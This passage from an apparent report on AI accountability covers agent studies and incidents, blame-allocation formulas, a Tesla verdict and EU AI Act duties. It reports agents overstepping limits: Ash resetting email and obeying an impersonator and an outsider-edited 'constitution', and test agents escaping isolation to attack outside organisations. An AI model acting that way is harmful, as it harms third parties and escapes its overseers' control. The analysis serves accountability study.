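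Shapira and colleagues later write that Ash deleted the owner's entire mail server, which overstates the damage. They ask who was at fault and list the woman who made the request, the agent, the owner, the developers of OpenClaw and the developer of the model. They leave the question open, as they do for the study as a whole, where the candidates are the owner, the person whose request triggered the action and the organisation that deployed the agent. Each is a plausible choice in at least three of the cases:

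| Case | Requester | Owner | Deploying organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash resets the email account | Asked for the reset and approved it twice | Set no limits on what strangers could request | Allowed unrestricted commands |
| Ash deletes its memory and instruction files | Posed as the owner | Had not given Ash a reliable way to recognise him | Let a display name count as proof of identity |
| Ash removes people from a chat server | Wrote the list of people to ban | Did not check what Ash had stored in memory | Let Ash follow a document that an outsider could edit |

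The second case shows how easily someone else can use an owner's authority. When a researcher took the owner's display name in a shared channel, Ash checked the account number behind the name and refused to cooperate. The researcher then used the same name to open a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation. This time Ash accepted the name and carried out the orders. In a later test, a researcher used the same trick to make Ash email its contacts a false accusation against a named person.

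In the third case, the requester persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The requester could still edit the document, and added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways. On one holiday, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent unprompted. A log of Ash's conversations would not contain the edited rules, so an investigator would need a copy of the document from that day.

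People can also misread who is acting. An owner saw two agents replying to each other, apparently without end, and shut one down. In fact, a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going. The researchers then set up such an exchange deliberately, and it lasted at least nine days.

Shapira and colleagues trace many of these failures to the lack of a *stakeholder model*, a representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes to everyone else. Their agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. A language model also receives instructions and ordinary data as the same kind of text, so a login check cannot fully solve the problem. The credentials that South and colleagues propose might have stopped the impostor, but they would have prevented the email reset only if someone had already decided that strangers could not order one.

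The study does not measure how often agents fail. One successful attempt is enough to show that a failure is possible, and several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The agents also refused many requests, including one to forge an email's sender. But the mail reset shows that a complete and undisputed record of who typed what can still leave open which of five candidates was at fault.

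### Tests that reached outside companies

A similar problem arose on a much larger scale in July 2026. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents, which were taking part in a test of hacking skills, had probably carried it out. OpenAI described the events in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

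METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published its own investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked, not to steal the answers.

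| Party | What it knew | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as developer and apparently evaluator | That it was testing hacking skills; by 20 July, that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | The agents and their isolation |
| Hugging Face, as victim | By 16 July, that an attack had taken place | Its own systems and what it disclosed |

OpenAI therefore had nearly all the control, but Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Giving each agent an identifier would probably not have helped Hugging Face, since an intruder has no reason to show it. The company that runs the agents has to record what they send to the outside world and compare that record with reports of attacks.

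Knowing which 700 agents took part matters for repairing the system, but the people who approved the test, arranged the isolation and were supposed to watch for breaches must answer for the attack. They also needed a realistic chance of noticing a breach. One person would need 29 working weeks to read 70,000 messages and files at one minute each, so supervising the agents that way could easily have produced a responsibility vacuum.

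In the second incident, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, three of its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a harmful software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Models from Meta and Google also entered outside companies during misconfigured tests.

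The word "misconfigured" draws attention away from the model and towards whoever set up the test, which may be the developer or an outside evaluator. An evaluator may control the network settings without knowing everything the model can do, and a developer who knows the model well may never see those settings. Each could blame the other unless they had agreed beforehand who would check that the test had no route to real systems. The affected organisations had no part in such an agreement. At least three months passed between the earliest of these tests and Anthropic's disclosure, so a victim that found signs of intrusion in April might have spent that time looking for a human attacker.

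Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, reported that the company had halted external cyber evaluations. Anthropic had the power to halt them, just as OpenAI had control over its agents. Both companies could stop the tests without first settling who was to blame.

### What record-keeping does to the people who keep records

Jenkins and colleagues consider logs necessary but not sufficient for dealing with incidents like these. Another company may hold the log a supervisor needs, or the supervisor may have the log but no authority to act on it. Detailed logs also create a privacy problem, because the firm's log of its recruitment agent could contain everything applicants wrote about their families. The workshop's suggestions include giving each reader only the part of the log they need and deleting routine data sooner than evidence of an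 incident.

Record-keeping also changes how people work. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 1993 theory by Philip Agre, who argued that someone has to divide work into units before a computer can track it, and that employees then adapt to those units. For example, some employers record when staff tap a card at the office door. Employees responded with "coffee badging", tapping in briefly and leaving again, and Amazon then began to count only visits of at least two hours. *Accountability capture* is the same process when records are kept to hold an organisation to account for its algorithms.

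Chappidi and colleagues recruited 400 professionals with software experience through an online research platform and surveyed the first 100 who reported working with or managing algorithmic systems. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less.

| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Their organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
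| Record-keeping had changed the organisation | 58% |
| Their organisation uses the records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| Employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23% |
| Employees had changed their behaviour | 22% |
| Someone outside had questioned or challenged the records | 11% |

Of the 58 people who reported organisational changes, 50 said most of them were good. One said colleagues had become more serious about documenting what mattered. But others described employees who grew depressed or did less, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". In the most worrying example, staff changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit, so an auditor would have found records that were complete but misleading.

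The survey cannot establish how common evasion is, because each respondent gave only one person's view of an organisation and managers may not notice the most successful cases. It also covers algorithmic systems in general, but we can reasonably expect similar evasion from people who direct AI agents. If the firm judged its personnel manager by how rarely her agents exceeded their permissions, she could grant them wider permissions at the start. The log would then show fewer breaches, although the agents would be under less control.

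The first and last rows of the table may be the most important. Nearly nine in ten of these organisations keep automatic records, but only about one in ten had received a query or challenge about them from outside. A log can identify an action without making anyone answer for it. The woman who received the stray invitation could learn from a perfect log that the scheduling agent sent it, on the personnel manager's authority, at 9:14 on a Tuesday. She would still need someone at the firm whose job was to read the log, tell her whether the firm wanted to interview her, and correct the list. The firm would get more accurate records if it kept them out of staff appraisals, and the records would be more useful if that person had to check them whenever an applicant complained.

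## How is blame divided among several contributors?

A complete log can show that several people contributed to a harm without showing how much each is to blame. When the agent Ash reset its owner's email account, five parties could be blamed. Computer scientists have proposed formulas for dividing responsibility in such cases, but juries and the public assign blame without them and often reach different results.

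### Degrees of responsibility

A common test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test breaks down when there are more causes than the outcome needed. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made a difference, although the voters clearly elected him. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore count how many other things would have to change before one contribution became decisive. If k is the smallest such number, then

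degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before any remaining vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of his six voters is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. The five who voted for his opponent have a degree of 0.

The same calculation works for an AI system. Suppose the hospital's software sends a chest X-ray to the back of the queue if the diagnostic model gives it a low score or if it is labelled "routine". The vendor's update has made the model miss a collapsed lung, and the hospital's IT department has mislabelled every image from the portable scanners as routine. The patient waits three hours and suffers lasting harm. Either fault alone would have caused the delay. If someone had corrected one, the other would have been decisive, so k is 1 and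 each party's degree is 1/2. If the software had required both a low score and a routine label to delay the X-ray, each party's degree would be 1.

The vendor made the same mistake in both versions, but its degree of responsibility doubles in the second. The measure reflects how critical a contribution was, and Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also point out that American tort law often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because of another's. Under *joint and several liability*, the patient could recover all the damages from the hospital if the vendor had no money, and the hospital would have to pursue the vendor for the vendor's share.

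The result also depends on how the analyst models the case. If the model of the 11–0 election has one variable for the first voter and one for the other ten combined, the first voter's degree of responsibility rises from 1/6 to 1/2. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this sensitivity as an advantage because it makes people argue about which model fits the facts. But a company that draws its own map could choose the version that suits it, so the map should show how it groups people and teams.

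The basic formula also leaves out the size of a contribution. Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights, giving the example of two people who dump 900 and 100 pounds of garbage on a porch that can hold 999. They say the unweighted degree is 1/2 for each person. By their own formula it should be 1, since removing either load would have saved the porch, but their point about size still holds.

### What the contributors believed

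Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility an actor should expect to have, given their beliefs before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

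Suppose the vendor thought there was a 10% chance that its update would miss collapsed lungs on portable images, and had no reason to suspect the hospital's labels. Its degree of blame would be 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If it had tested the update on those images, it would have found the fault, and its blame for releasing the update anyway would be close to 1. A lawyer for the patient would argue for the second figure, because a careful vendor would have run the test. Legal theories differ on whether blame should depend on what the actor believed, should have believed, or believed afterwards.

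This approach also helps with harms that show up only as a higher rate. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbour catches one, the chance that the spraying made the difference is 10/30, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3, and he might owe $100 for a cold that costs $300. Similarly, if an update raised the share of late readings from 20% to 30%, nobody could tell which patients it had harmed, but the vendor could owe each patient with a late reading a third of their loss.

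Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, sets conditions that someone must meet to be responsible at all. The actor had control over the action, the action caused the outcome, and the actor believed that another action would have avoided responsibility. To keep the last condition from being circular, Beckers specifies two ways to meet it:

- the actor believed that an alternative would have made the outcome less likely;
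- the actor believed that an alternative would have left the outcome equally likely, but made it less likely that they were the one who caused it.

The second covers two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment, each certain that the other will fire. Neither believes that holding back would save the victim, so nobody is responsible under a definition based only on the probability of death. Beckers calls this unacceptable, and under his own definition both are responsible. His definition would also apply to a provider that sells the logistics firm a tool it knows is unfair to carers and justifies the sale by saying that a rival would otherwise sell the firm an identical one.

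The two conditions can conflict, and Beckers gives priority to preventing the outcome. In another of his examples, an assassin can flip a switch that raises the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100% but lowers the chance that his own choice causes it from 60% to 40%. He is responsible if he flips it, because otherwise people could reduce their responsibility by making a disaster certain.

Beckers intends the definition for AI systems themselves, which Porter and colleagues exclude from moral responsibility. Beckers also treats the control condition as met whenever the program runs correctly. The causal and epistemic conditions work equally well for people, but someone mapping responsibility cannot assume that a person had control. The recruiter who had 36 seconds for each rejection may fail the control condition whatever he believed.

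### Shares that add up to the whole

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. Two people can each score 1, so a court or insurer can't use the scores to divide costs between them. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, divide a fixed total using the *Shapley value*, which economists use to share the gains or costs of cooperation.

Friedenberg and Halpern begin with 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten people overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects more than ten others to overfish, so his own restraint would save nothing, and a measure of individual blame assigns him almost none. Yet the group is clearly to blame if it could easily have agreed on a limit. They therefore first calculate the group's blame from how far it could have reduced the chance of the harm and what it would have had to sacrifice to do so. If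 the fishermen could not coordinate because they had no common language, even the group's blame would be low. Organisations beyond one another's accountability horizon have a similar excuse, though it is weaker if they chose not to find out who else was involved.

The group's blame then has to be divided. The rules are that the shares add up to the total, that names make no difference, and that someone who contributes more to the blame of every possible group does not get a smaller share. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three. If v(S) is the blame of group S and there are n people, person j's share is the sum, over every group S that includes j, of

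(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! × [v(S) − v(S without j)]

This amounts to adding people to the group one at a time, noting how much blame each adds, and averaging over every possible order.

Suppose the head of radiology had also cancelled an hourly check of the back of the queue, which would have caught the patient's X-ray. She could have prevented the delay on her own by keeping the check. The vendor and the IT department could have prevented it only together, since either fault was enough to cause it. If prevention cost nothing, v is 1 for any group that includes her or both of them, and 0 for any other. Of the six orders in which the three can join the group, she makes prevention possible in four, the vendor in one and the IT department in one.

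| Contributor | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| IT department | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Head of radiology | 1 | 2/3 |
| Total | 2 | 1 |

Two-thirds of the blame goes to the person who failed to catch the mistakes, and one-third to those who made them. This seems harsh if she cancelled the check because the hospital had cut her staff. The full version of the measure accounts for this by reducing blame when prevention is costly. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example of a committee that votes down a good bill, a member's blame is about 0.120 if the cost of changing her vote is 500, and about 0.073 if it is 2,000. Someone still has to estimate the costs, and the hospital and the head of radiology would probably give different figures.

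Some also doubt that the shares should add up to the whole. The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that collective responsibility may not divide among members, just as nobody can say how much of a stew's flavour comes from each ingredient. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) offers a rule that never gives anyone too much blame but does not distribute the whole amount. That seems better for judging people, because the blame for an accident need not total 100%. Shapley shares suit compensation better, because compensation has to cover the whole loss. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Ferey and Dehez, who found that such shares fit some earlier court decisions on harms that several people caused in sequence.

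### Where blame lands in practice

After a crash, people assign blame without calculating Shapley shares. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, but a *moral crumple zone* protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the plane. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to how the automation had left them unprepared. The safety driver in the Tempe collision was in a similar position, although she is a less sympathetic example because she was streaming a television programme.

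A *liability sink* is the legal counterpart. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to a doctor who receives an AI recommendation and makes the final decision. The doctor may do little more than check that the recommendation looks sensible, without understanding how the system reached it, but is still liable if it harms the patient. An employer or insurer may pay the damages, but the doctor still has to live with the finding of negligence and its effect on their career.

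Experiments partly support these accounts. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, they blamed the human more. But Liu and Du (2021), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, found that people reacted more harshly to a crash caused by automation than to one caused by a human. People do not simply excuse machines, and the operator seems most exposed to blame when both have failed.

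In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose choice of dose had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following the recommendation than for rejecting it. When the system had recommended something unusual, the doctor got no similar benefit from rejecting it and giving standard care. In a later mock-trial experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, participants were more likely to find against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI tool had flagged it than if the tool had missed it too. A hospital that installs such a tool may therefore increase its radiologists' risk of being found liable, even if they had good reason to distrust its alerts.

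According to Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, the formal degree of responsibility broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) based a model of these intuitions on the same measure, but warn that people can judge someone causally responsible without blaming them. Judgments also depend on whether an actor behaved typically. Beckers cites experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado in which people held the actor who had behaved typically more responsible when either of two actions was enough to cause the outcome, but the one who had behaved atypically more responsible when both actions were needed.

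All these participants judged short, invented stories. A jury can spend weeks on a case and may see a company's internal documents, which could change how it divides the blame.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

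In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It assigned the other 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the victims' side and was not a defendant. Tesla had to pay its percentage of the losses, plus punitive damages that applied to it alone:

| | Full amount | Tesla's part |
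|---|---|---|
| Loss to Benavides's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Loss to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

The formulas would have produced different shares. If the crash needed both McGee's inattention and a failing by Tesla, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Their Shapley shares are equal if preventing the crash would have been equally burdensome for both. The jury could also consider how badly each had behaved, which neither calculation includes. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that how far someone departed from accepted standards matters in law, but leave this for future work.

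The judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Curley (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, that the company was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash. The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Because these arguments are about cause, a win for Tesla could remove its 33% share of the blame as well as the punitive damages.

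Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) makes a narrower argument, about the punitive damages only. It contends that the award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible and because Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The second reason would be a good one if it were true, but the first is weak. Punitive damages punish misconduct rather than divide the loss, and someone who contributed a third of the harm may have behaved worse than the person who contributed the rest.

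The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. A limit based on Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million and would cut the punitive damages by $72 million, while one based on the full $129 million would be $387 million and cut nothing. The share of blame the jury assigned to Tesla could therefore affect the punitive damages as well as the compensation. Electrek, a news site that has often criticised Tesla, objects that such a limit would weaken the main benefit of the case, which was to let a jury see internal evidence and compare Tesla's marketing with what Autopilot did.

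If the verdict stands, it will show that others can share the blame with a distracted driver. It also gives mappers a reason to record what the provider told users about a system, because a provider that encourages people to trust its product contributes to their inattention. Mappers who recorded only tasks would attribute that inattention entirely to the operator.

### When nobody seems to be to blame

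All these ways of dividing blame assume that at least one contributor deserves some. Matthias's example of machines that keep learning cast doubt on this, and in 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He argued that if a weapon chooses its own targets, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer, and pointless to blame the weapon.

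The argument seems strongest where an AI agent has no owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies and years later harms someone. They propose giving such agents a limited legal status so that a court could seize their funds or shut down their software. Maritime law has a precedent, in which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is beyond its reach. The proposal might compensate a victim if the agent had money and the court could find it. It would not show that anyone deserved blame, and a company could use it to avoid liability by releasing agents with no owner and very little money.

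Anyone who accepts that AI creates responsibility gaps should leave the map's entry for moral blame empty when nobody meets the conditions for blame. Naming the operator anyway would create a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The map still needs to show who pays for the harm and who explains what happened.

Other philosophers think existing practices are adequate. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the various ways we hold people responsible are flexible enough to cover AI. If nobody foresaw a particular error, we can still ask why a company released a system whose errors it could not foresee, and expect it to make amends. Beckers's example of the assassins also suggests that some gaps come from a faulty definition, since neither assassin is responsible under one definition and both are under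 another, for the same shots.

This view is persuasive when an organisation knowingly took a risk. If the hospital's vendor released a model that kept learning from new images and never retested it, the vendor could not excuse itself by saying the model had changed. The view is weaker when everyone took reasonable care, because knowing that something might go wrong is not the same as foreseeing the specific harm to a patient. When the map has an apparent gap, the mapper should look further back and add who decided to release the system, when they decided and what they knew then about its unpredictability.

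A third group accepts that gaps exist but thinks some are welcome. John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), considers choices in which every option wrongs someone, such as which of two patients gets the only ventilator. The person who chooses may suffer guilt and blame whatever they do, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare them. Lauritz Munch and colleagues argue in *The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) that being responsible for wrongdoing can be bad for a person even if the choice was not tragic and causes them no distress. That gives us some reason to automate decisions that carry a high risk of wrongdoing, though other reasons may outweigh it.

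Danaher's argument is somewhat persuasive in the ventilator case, where blaming a doctor would achieve little. It doesn't justify a responsibility gap for the payroll tool, because marking down carers was an avoidable choice. Munch and colleagues identify a real benefit, but it goes to the people who would otherwise have done wrong. Those the system harms may lose an apology or an admission of fault. A company would also benefit from describing its own gaps as welcome.

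If an organisation chooses to accept a gap in responsibility, its map should therefore show that the choice was deliberate. A hospital that let software allocate ventilators would record who approved the criteria, why they thought no individual doctor should carry the blame, and whether patients had any say. It would also name someone to explain the decision to the family of a patient who did not get one.

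## Who can demand an answer, and under what law?

The hospital that let software allocate its ventilators could name a doctor to explain each decision. A bereaved family could make that doctor answer only if the law gave them a right to the explanation and a forum where they could enforce it. A map of legal duties therefore needs to record, beside each duty and the actor who owes it, which forum can enforce it and whether the person harmed can start proceedings there.

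### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. Most of these duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include software for filtering job applications, so the logistics firm's screening tool would be high-risk if the firm were in the EU.

The provider of such a tool must manage its risks, check the training data, write documentation and instructions, and assess whether the tool meets the Act's requirements before selling it. For hiring tools, the provider does this assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the deduction for employment gaps before the tool scores applicants. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* explains that the provider must also put its name on the system or its documents, so the firm at least knows whom to ask.

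The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the firm's own duties as deployer. The firm must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. If the firm has reason to think that the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

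| Duty | Who owes it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Test and document the tool, and make it possible to oversee | Provider | National market surveillance authority |
| Assign capable overseers, monitor, keep logs, suspend | Deployer | National market surveillance authority |
| Explain a decision to the person it affects | Deployer | The same authority; possibly a national court |
| Give the provider information and technical access | Developer, under a written agreement | Provider, by suing on the agreement |
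| Control the risks of the most powerful models and report serious incidents | Developer | The European Commission, through its AI Office |

A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the main duties of a provider or deployer. The payroll applicant could complain to it, but her role would be closer to a witness's than a party's, because the authority would not have to rule on her case and any fine would go to the state.

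Reed and colleagues criticise the Act for encouraging box-ticking. An inspector can confirm that the firm kept logs and named an overseer without judging whether either made anyone safer. They also describe an incentive for firms to monitor their tools less. A firm that monitors its tool closely collects evidence against itself, and a single finding of bias may reveal breaches of the AI Act, data protection law and the rules of its industry. If it monitors very little, it can more plausibly claim that it did not know.

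### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties by changing what it bought. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways for this to happen:

- the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system;
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

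If the firm uses a general-purpose chatbot instead of its screening tool to score applications, it creates a high-risk system, because nobody sold the chatbot for hiring. The firm then owes the risk management, documentation and testing that it used to leave to the provider. A personnel manager who switches to save on a subscription may not realise that the firm has taken on these duties.

Substantial modifications are harder to identify. Roughly, they are changes that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affect the system's purpose or its compliance with the Act. Moving the cut-off from 60 to 65 with a setting the provider supplied probably would not qualify, but retraining the tool on the firm's past hires might. The EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on this question and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems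 under the AI Act* (2026).

After the change, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but the amended Article 25 requires it to help the new provider. It must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. One line in the terms of use could therefore leave the logistics firm with all the duties of a provider and no help from the original provider in meeting them.

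Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on what information, access and assistance the supplier will give. Free, open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms. A small provider may still have to accept what the supplier offers, but it will have a legal reason to ask for more.

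### Oversight, rights assessments and explanations

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a human overseer can understand its limits, notice faults, resist automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The recruiter with 36 seconds for each rejection has authority but hardly any support. Whether the firm has broken the law is less certain, because Article 26 lets it organise its own resources and sets no minimum time for a decision. A regulator would have to argue that 36 seconds is too short, and experiments that cast doubt on human oversight would support that argument. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened the training requirement by replacing a duty to ensure that staff understand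 AI with a duty to take measures that support their understanding.

Article 27, as adopted in 2024, requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use it, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The Swedish municipality would have to assess its recruitment tool but the logistics firm would not, even though both tools could do the same harm to an applicant.

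Article 86 contains the right that most directly answers the applicant's question. A person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision it made using a high-risk system, if the decision significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision, so it would not be enough to say that the tool produced the score.

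Brännström and colleagues suggest that an explanation is meaningful to a person in a given role if it settles the questions that person legitimately needs to answer. They offer this as a structural test, not as legal doctrine. To meet it, the firm would need to learn from the provider that nine points came off for a gap in employment, so that it could tell the applicant. Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer alone, so the applicant has no equivalent claim against the company that chose the deduction.

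### What applies before December 2027

None of the high-risk duties binds the firm yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployer's duties now start on 2 December 2027 for these stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The later date would probably apply to the hospital's X-ray model, since it is a medical device. EU lawmakers cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

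It is less clear when people will start to benefit from the right to an explanation in Article 86. The article is in the chapter on enforcement, while the postponement concerns the chapter on high-risk systems, so a lawyer could argue that the right already exists. But the right depends on the high-risk classification, and a deployer that does not yet have to keep logs may have few records to base an explanation on.

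Until then, EU data protection law is more useful to the applicant. It gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that software makes about them without real human involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes such a decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. The applicant could argue that her score of 54 was the decision, regardless of what the recruiter did in 36 seconds. In 2025 the court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrets must let an authority or court weigh them against that right. The applicant could take her case to a data protection authority or sue, and this is the only route described so far that she can start herself.

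### Compensation for defective software

A patient whose lung collapses in a hospital queue needs compensation more than an explanation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive.

The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it arrives on a disk or runs on someone else's servers. It exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale.

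The vendor's Monday update made the X-ray model miss collapsed lungs. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The vendor could not use this defence, because an update under its control caused the defect.

Several companies can be liable for the same harm. If a defective model from the developer caused the vendor's product to fail, both would be jointly and severally liable, so the patient could claim the full amount from either. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. The hospital, which only used the model and labelled some images wrongly, would not be liable under this directive, though it might be under national negligence law. Its labelling errors would not reduce what the vendor owes the patient.

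Under these rules, the patient can be paid without working out Shapley shares or tracing the whole supply chain. Once the patient has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose the evidence it holds, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The logs could still be gone by then, because the patient normally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, its cause and who is responsible, while the AI Act only requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A hospital that expects claims should keep its logs for longer.

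The payroll applicant has no claim under the directive, which covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not discrimination or a lost job by itself. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Defendants who blame the machine

A California law, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing.

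AB 316 removes one defence and creates no new liability. A defendant can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. If the logistics firm's scheduling agent revealed every candidate's email address, the firm could not defend itself in a Californian court by saying that the agent had decided to do so. It could still blame the maker of the tool for failing to hide addresses by default. This distinction seems right, because a court can question the maker but not the agent.

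Regulators in Europe have met the same defence. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that it had not understood the model well. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this, saying that an organisation is responsible for the system it deploys and the output it uses.

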